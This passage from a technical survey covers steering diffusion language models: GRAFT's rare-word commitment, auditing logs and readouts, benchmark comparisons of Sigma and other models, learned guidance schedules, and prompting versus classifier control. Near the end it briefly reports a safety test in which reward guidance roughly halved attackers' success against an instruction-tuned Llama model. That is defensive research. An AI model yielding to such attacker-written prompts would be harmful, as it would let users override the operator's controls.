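The gain depends on which words GRAFT commits. When Yang and Pan used the same procedure on the smallest ELF model but committed the most probable word instead of the rare one, the rate rose only from 0.42 to 0.45. Choosing the best of four ordinary texts gave a rate of 0.50. GRAFT takes only 2.2 times as long as ordinary generation.

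The effect on fluency is less clear. An earlier version of GRAFT raised the smallest model's perplexity from 26 to between 46 and 50, mainly because of a correction that Yang and Pan added to prevent repetition. Some increase is unavoidable when a text contains more rare words. By GPT-2 Large's scores, the committed words fit their context no worse than rare words in human text do, but no human readers judged the results. The words GRAFT commits are plausible under the model but not necessarily true. In a test on news summaries, GRAFT had no detectable effect on how often the summaries included names that the article didn't support.

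GRAFT's log contains much of what an auditor would want. For every committed word, it records the position, the word the model would otherwise have favoured, both probabilities and the word in the finished text. One run of 200 texts produced 6,220 entries, or about 31 per text. The other tokens, more than 900 in each text, have no entries.

### Nudging or replacing a single word

Yang and Pan restart the model because gentler methods failed. In one test, they pushed chosen positions slightly towards a target word's vector over several steps. Rare words made up between 4.49% and 5.00% of the text, compared with 4.68% without pushes. Neither these pushes nor pushes towards a random word had any effect, because later denoising steps undid the changes.

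Stronger interventions kept the target word but damaged the text around it. This evidence comes from a slightly different test, in which the system decoded words partway through generation, converted them back into vectors and held them in place. Holding 3% to 15% of positions this way raised the share of rare words to between 6.5% and 9.9%, but also multiplied the rate of non-words by 2.2 to 4.5. Mixing decoded words into every position was worse, raising perplexity from 29 to at least 699 at half strength or more.

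None of these tests used classifier guidance. A classifier's gradient can move every position together at every step, in whichever direction raises the score, without aiming for a particular word. The sentiment results show that continuous models respond to classifier guidance. But these tests suggest that a user can't reliably correct an invented name by adjusting its vector.

Regenerating the text works better because, if the user supplies the right name before the first step, ELF can fit the words on both sides to it. Setting the logits can also make an autoregressive model write the name, but the model can't adjust the words before it. Masked discrete diffusion models, like ELF, can fit the words on both sides.

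### Token probabilities in one-hot flows

In one-hot flows such as that of Lee and colleagues, the denoiser outputs token probabilities at every step, which weakens the objection that continuous states are unreadable. The distilled version also computes a token distribution before each jump. An auditor could calculate the divergence between the predictions before and after each guidance update, as with a logit edit.

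With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most of the decisions fall in a narrow interval near the end. Lee and colleagues measure progress by P(t), the share of tokens that would come out wrong if generation stopped at time t. They then define a new time scale,

τ(t) = 1 − P(t) × V / (V − 1)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, and space the steps evenly along it. In a text of 1,024 tokens written in 1,024 steps, an average of about one more token becomes readable at each step, which should make for a fairly orderly log.

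But these probabilities differ in meaning from an autoregressive model's, because the flow never samples a token from them. A probability of 0.6 for "cold" is the denoiser's estimate, given the noisy state, that the clean text has "cold" in that position. It isn't the chance that this run will end in "cold", since a deterministic flow always produces the same text from the same starting noise.

The predictions also describe each position separately. If "new york" and "san diego" are the only options and are equally likely, each of the four words gets 50% at its position, and the log doesn't show that "new diego" is impossible.

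LangFlow computes a token distribution at each of its 256 steps, but it passes on the average of the word vectors, weighted by that distribution, instead of choosing a word. It still wrote rare words at only 0.77 times the human rate. A one-hot flow, which Yang and Pan didn't test, might do better because an average of one-hot vectors preserves each candidate's probability exactly.

### What simple readouts miss

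ELF converts its vectors to tokens with a decoder that normally runs the whole network over all positions at once. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) replaced this decoder with a linear formula that reads one position at a time. On finished states, the formula gave the same token as the full decoder 97.17% of the time for ELF and 95.74% for AURORA, another continuous model.

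At ELF's rate, the simple readout would get about 29 tokens wrong in a text of 1,024. The errors were concentrated among rare words and numbers, so an auditor relying on it would most often be misled about names, dates and prices. When Du and Ma applied the same formulas to versions of the models that write news summaries, agreement fell to about 89% for ELF and 90% for AURORA.

Some errors also mattered more than others. Du and Ma corrected half of the misread tokens in each text, in different orders, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large. Correcting rare words first improved ELF's score by 0.0096 nats per token compared with a random order. Starting with the tokens the full decoder was least certain about worsened it by 0.0181. These effects are small, but they show that two readouts with the same agreement rate can produce texts of different quality.

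The vector at a position doesn't fully determine the word decoded there. Du and Ma held eight vectors in each text fixed and changed only the vectors around them. The full decoder then changed between 1.07% and 2.44% of the words at the fixed positions, depending on the model. A guidance update can therefore change a word without moving its vector, and a log of how far each position's vector moved would not show that change.

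Reading a text before it is finished is harder, even with the full decoder. In a run of 32 steps, numbered from 0 to 31, the decoded tokens matched the final ones as follows:

| Step | Agreement with the final text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 76.2% |
| 24 | 89.5% |
| 31 | 99.96% |

Rare words and numbers were often the last to settle. By the end, 94.7% of all positions had a stable top token whose logit was at least 8 above the runner-up's, making it about 3,000 times as probable or more. The share was 79.8% for numbers and 81.4% for rare words. Yang and Pan followed one invented name as it changed from "Plenko" to "Rocelli" and "Navelli" before ending as "Specto". Intermediate readings show when a name changed, but an early reading does not reliably predict the final text.

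Nor does the distance that a state moves show how much the text will change. Du and Ma found that ELF's decoder was far more sensitive in some directions than in others when they compared random directions, a sentiment direction and the decoder's own gradient. They also estimated how far a state could move before its token changed:

(logit of the token − logit of its rival) / ‖gradient of that difference‖

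The token still changed in 27 of 198 pushes that stayed within this distance. The estimate was useful for ranking tokens by how easily they change, but it can't guarantee that a guidance update won't change a word.

Du and Ma's agreement rates and the word counts in *GRAFT* come from text generated without an attribute classifier steering it. A direct way to test the effect of guidance would be to generate each text twice from the same noise, with and without the classifier's gradient, then decode both at every step and compare their names, numbers and rare words. Guidance might worsen the loss of rare words, since strong guidance tends to reduce variety, but neither study measured this.

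### A log is not an explanation

A log of logits shows how steering changed each word's score, but not why the model or the classifier scored it as they did. In FUDGE's couplet, a log would have shown that the classifier raised the probability of "pretty", but not that the extra word put the rhyme in the right place. A DExperts log can separate the expert's contribution from the anti-expert's, but both are neural networks, and their outputs don't show what they learned from their training texts.

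To find a cause, an auditor has to change one thing and run the model again. For example, Yang and Pan's test with the most probable words showed that the choice of word produced the gain and the restarts did not. Such experiments are possible with either kind of control. In a deterministic flow, the auditor only has to reuse the starting noise. With an autoregressive model, the auditor has to draw tokens with the same random numbers, and once one token differs, every later token has a different context.

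Such experiments can show that the classifier changed a particular word, but not which feature of the text it responded to. Using logits instead of gradients doesn't reveal the feature either, since the same classifier can supply either one.

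## Whether the early advantage holds for current models

Diffusion-LM had 80 million parameters when it beat its competitors on syntax in 2022, and the flow model that beat discrete models at guided generation had 179 million. People now write with far larger models, which they control by typing instructions. Continuous models have started to catch up in size. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, a family of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and tests it mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The results show whether continuous models have overcome their earlier weakness in language modelling, but they don't establish whether the advantage on syntax survives.

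### The continuous models of 2026

The smaller models include ELF and LangFlow, which both underuse rare words. Dilip and colleagues worked with ELF, whose largest version has 652 million parameters, and a flow of 1.7 billion parameters. Even with guidance, the larger flow only came close to discrete diffusion models on multiple-choice questions. Dilip and colleagues concede that continuous models still underperform autoregressive ones.

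A plain continuous flow can be much worse than that. Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, trained several models on Python programs that solve school mathematics problems, then tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems. The table shows each model's best result across several sampling temperatures.

| Model | Correct answers | Programs using an undefined variable |
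|---|---|---|
| One-hot flow | 4.4% | 48.1% |
| One-hot flow with self-conditioning | 8.3% | 37.6% |
| DoubleCat | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| SemiCat | 32.9% | 10.4% |
| Masked discrete diffusion | 28.3% | 11.2% |
| Random-token discrete diffusion | 33.7% | 7.8% |

The one-hot flow is the same type of model that Lee and colleagues guided successfully. It could change every position at every step, but nearly half its programs referred to a variable that didn't exist, so access to the whole text doesn't guarantee that distant parts will agree.

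Davis and colleagues trace much of the problem to a mismatch between training and generation. Late in the process, the training examples are almost clean text, with one definite word at each position. During generation, the flow follows averages of the words that are still possible, so it reaches states that were rare in training. Self-conditioning, which feeds the model its own previous prediction, exposes the model to some of these states. DoubleCat gets a larger improvement by blending the clean words with random probabilities during training.

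SemiCat goes further and reveals some of the true tokens at random, as discrete diffusion does. It reached 49.9% with longer training and a tuned sampler, although the discrete models were given neither. At 1.7 billion parameters, SemiCat beat discrete diffusion on four of six benchmarks and matched it on a fifth. But part of its state is no longer continuous, and a gradient presumably can't change a token that is already fixed.

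Yang and colleagues instead built Sigma from the weights of an autoregressive model, which they kept training to predict the next token while it learned to denoise. Sigma writes blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, denoising all the positions in a block together. The same network can also write one token at a time, so the two methods can be compared unusually closely. NLD, a masked diffusion model with the same architecture, can also write either way.

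The table gives average scores on six mathematics and coding tasks before instruction tuning, and on ten broader tasks afterwards. IFEval, one of the ten, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits and required keywords.

| Model | Way of writing | Six tasks | Ten tasks, tuned | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Discrete diffusion | 41.8 | 37.2 | 59.9 |
| Dream-7B | Discrete diffusion | 58.7 | 40.5 | 62.5 |
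| NLD-8B | Discrete diffusion | 70.2 | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| NLD-8B | Autoregressive | 69.7 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Sigma-8B | Continuous diffusion | 71.2 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Sigma-8B | Autoregressive | 67.5 | 58.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Autoregressive | 68.9 | 62.8 | 87.4 |

Before instruction tuning, Sigma has the highest average score, by about one point. It uses 256 denoising steps per block, or eight passes through the network per token, but a distilled version still scores 67.9 with eight steps per block. After tuning, NLD in autoregressive mode leads Sigma by more than four points. In Yang and colleagues' own results for the 8-billion-parameter models, Sigma also scores below NLD on MATH-500 and AIME, whichever decoding mode NLD uses, although they name both as examples of hard reasoning tasks on which Sigma wins after tuning.

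Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *LLaCO* for another continuous model with 8 billion parameters, also adapted from a pretrained one. They report that it beats earlier continuous models and rivals discrete diffusion models of similar size. Long texts remain difficult for continuous models in general. According to *RangeSWA* (2026), these models tend to repeat themselves and become incoherent when they write past the length of their training texts.

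Continuous models can now compete with discrete diffusion, and the large gap in language modelling that held back Diffusion-LM has narrowed a great deal. The best continuous models relied on autoregressive weights or discrete tokens to achieve this.

### Guidance that improves quality

Most guidance in these models is meant to improve the text regardless of its topic. Dilip and colleagues' method, probe guidance, uses the autoguidance formula but takes its weak prediction from a probe, a small network that reads the frozen model's hidden states and adds about 2% to the model's computation. The probe works best on an early layer, because a late layer already contains most of the model's final prediction, which leaves little difference between the two predictions to amplify.

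Perplexity fell from 38 to 23 on ELF-L, the largest ELF, at a unigram entropy of 5.40, roughly that of the web text it models. On a one-hot flow with 170 million parameters, perplexity fell from 79 to 65 at equal entropy.

Dilip and colleagues also tried using an early copy of the model as the weak one. Early in training, both types of model go through a phase in which they keep repeating phrases. A copy from this phase worked as a guide, but every later copy failed. Dilip and colleagues conclude that guidance works by steering the text away from repetition.

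Sigma uses classifier-free guidance, which compares the word vectors the model predicts with and without the prompt and the preceding blocks. This makes the model respond more strongly to the prompt. With a random sampler and no other sharpening, guidance raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.4% to 82.4% on GSM8K and from 13.2% to 47.0% on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

Yang and colleagues then ran something close to the test missing from Lee and colleagues' comparison. Sigma's denoiser outputs token probabilities and uses them to take a weighted average of the word vectors, so the researchers could apply the difference between the two predictions to either the logits or the vectors in the same model. The table shows accuracy at the best strength found for each.

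| Task | Sampler | Guidance on logits | Guidance on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Random, 256 steps | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | Deterministic, 64 steps | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | Random, 256 steps | 29.7 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval | Deterministic, 64 steps | 53.8 | 56.2 |

Guiding the vectors works clearly better than guiding the logits in two settings, slightly better in a third, and equally well in the fourth. This is the best evidence that the continuous state is a good place to apply guidance. The likely reason, which also made the autoguidance comparison unfair, is that strong guidance on logits can promote an absurd word. Logit guidance worked best at a strength of 2 in every setting.

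The result supports only a limited conclusion. Sharpening the logits without comparing them to the unprompted prediction reached 79.1% on GSM8K with the random sampler, so much of the benefit comes from more confident predictions. Sigma also never samples a token from the edited logits during denoising, unlike an autoregressive model steered by FUDGE or DExperts. The signal in both columns is the change that the prompt makes to the model's own prediction, which may behave quite differently from the gradient of an outside classifier.

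### Attribute control at scale

The successes with classifiers come from systems with fewer than a billion parameters, such as Diffusion-LM and Stop-Think-AutoRegress. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Dilip and colleagues used a classifier to impose a sentiment, a length or a syntax tree. Jia and colleagues say that discrete diffusion restricts "smooth gradient-based steering", but they don't list steering among their contributions.

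Repeating the 2022 syntax test on Sigma looks feasible. Its word vectors have 16 numbers each, like Diffusion-LM's on restaurant reviews, so one could train the same kind of parser on noisy versions of them. A 14-word review would fit inside one block, and the gradient could rearrange all of it. In a longer text, guidance couldn't revise finished blocks, as in SSD-LM.

Guidance may also have only a few steps in which it can change a word. Jia and colleagues calculate that, with 4,096 numbers per word, the noise has to be about 14 times as large as the signal before another word becomes the closer match half the time. Under an ordinary schedule, nearly all the competition between words therefore happens in a short interval close to pure noise. Jia and colleagues put more steps into this interval. Lee and colleagues do the same for one-hot flows, where the interval lies near the end. A classifier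 would probably have to provide most of its guidance in this interval too.

### Learned schedules for LLaDA

There is more evidence on control at this scale for discrete diffusion. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) steered LLaDA-8B-Instruct by applying classifier-free guidance to its logits. Users normally fix the guidance strength γ in advance, but Zhou and Van de Cruys kept LLaDA frozen and trained a small network to choose γ during generation, from 13 values between 0 and 3. The network's inputs are how far generation has progressed, how many tokens are still masked and how confident LLaDA is. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the finished text, because a half-masked sentence is a poor guide to the final score. Averaging the network's choices over many runs gives one schedule for each task.

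The three tasks were writing a sentence with ten given keywords, shortening a sentence to between 40% and 80% of its length, and rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment. The table shows control success in per cent, with perplexity in brackets. The middle column shows results for the most successful of six hand-designed schedules.

| Task | Best fixed strength | Best hand-designed schedule | Learned schedule |
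|---|---|---|---|
| Ten keywords | 71.4 (61.3) | 73.8 (62.0) | 74.6 (56.2) |
| Length | 76.0 (301.9) | 87.2 (378.9) | 92.8 (205.6) |
| Positive to negative | 99.0 (184.7) | 98.6 (150.8) | 99.4 (145.2) |
| Negative to positive | 32.8 (137.2) | 38.6 (163.1) | 40.2 (110.1) |

Length control improved most, by almost 17 points over a fixed guidance strength, and the text also became more predictable. For length and keywords, the learned schedule starts weak, peaks in the first half and fades. The work on reward damping and late-stage errors also suggested weak guidance at both ends for continuous models. For sentiment, guidance starts strong and then declines, which makes sense if the model has to set the overall sentiment before the details.

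Some of the improvement may be specific to the measures used. The reward included control success and fluency, the same qualities that Zhou and Van de Cruys report, and they describe no external verifier. They also give no figures for LLaDA without guidance, so the table doesn't show how much the prompt alone achieved.

*Commitment Before Realization*, which comes from the same group, does compare the two. It ran LLaDA on 13 sets of 200 prompts, with constraints on words, structure and other features. Every set contained some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way. The paper derives a condition for when a small amount of guidance helps at a single step:

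change in the chance of success ≈ γ × Cov(δ, q)

δ is the amount that guidance adds to a choice, and q is the chance that the finished text will meet the request after that choice. Guidance helps only if it favours choices that lead to success. If the model has misunderstood the prompt, amplifying the prompt's influence may lead it further astray.

When guidance did help, most of the benefit came early. Switching it off at a suitable point for each prompt reduced success by no more than a small preset margin on each of the 13 sets, even though many tokens were still masked. Reopening tokens that LLaDA had already written also made some failed texts succeed. This supports the argument that revision helps control, although LLaDA is a discrete model.

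### Simply asking

Users can steer an instruction-tuned model with a prompt, without a classifier, gradients or access to its logits. If a user asks for a positive review of 14 words, the model usually produces something close. PPLM, FUDGE and Diffusion-LM all steered models that could not follow such a request, so their results don't show whether a separate control still works better than a prompt.

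Qwen3-8B scores 87.4 on IFEval, so it fails about one check in eight. The other models of similar size in Yang and colleagues' comparison fail between a fifth and two fifths of the checks. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones presumably do better.

Sigma can generate text by diffusion or from left to right, so comparing the two tests whether generation order matters once a model understands instructions. An 8-billion-parameter version without the extra spreading of word vectors scored 79.8 on IFEval with diffusion and 79.5 from left to right. The main 8-billion-parameter version scored 77.2 with diffusion and 78.1 from left to right. At 3 billion parameters, diffusion was 3.5 points worse in one version and 2.5 points better in the other. Denoising 32 positions together therefore gives no consistent advantage in following instructions. But IFEval doesn't test whether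 a model can match a complete syntax tree, the task where Diffusion-LM's lead was greatest.

None of these studies compares prompting with a separate classifier on the same task, so the case for adding a classifier has to rest on examples of prompting failing. The clearest examples involve exact requirements. LLaDA's output fell outside a generous length range 7% of the time even with its learned schedule, whereas a mask that counts tokens never misses the range. For users who need a guaranteed length or format, a logit mask is the better choice, whatever model they have.

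A separate classifier might also help when the model struggles to produce the desired property. LLaDA's best schedules for making negative reviews positive all worked by strengthening the prompt, and they succeeded on only 40% of reviews. A sentiment classifier would add information that the prompt doesn't contain, though guidance could also produce text that the classifier wrongly scores as positive.

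Prompting is least effective as a control when the person it is meant to restrain writes the prompt. With reward guidance, the operator can set the control where the attacker's text can't switch it off. In Lin and Zhang's safety test, for example, reward guidance roughly halved the attacker's success rate against an instruction-tuned Llama model.

For ordinary requests, adding a control can worsen the output, as a grammar mask did when Park and colleagues asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1.
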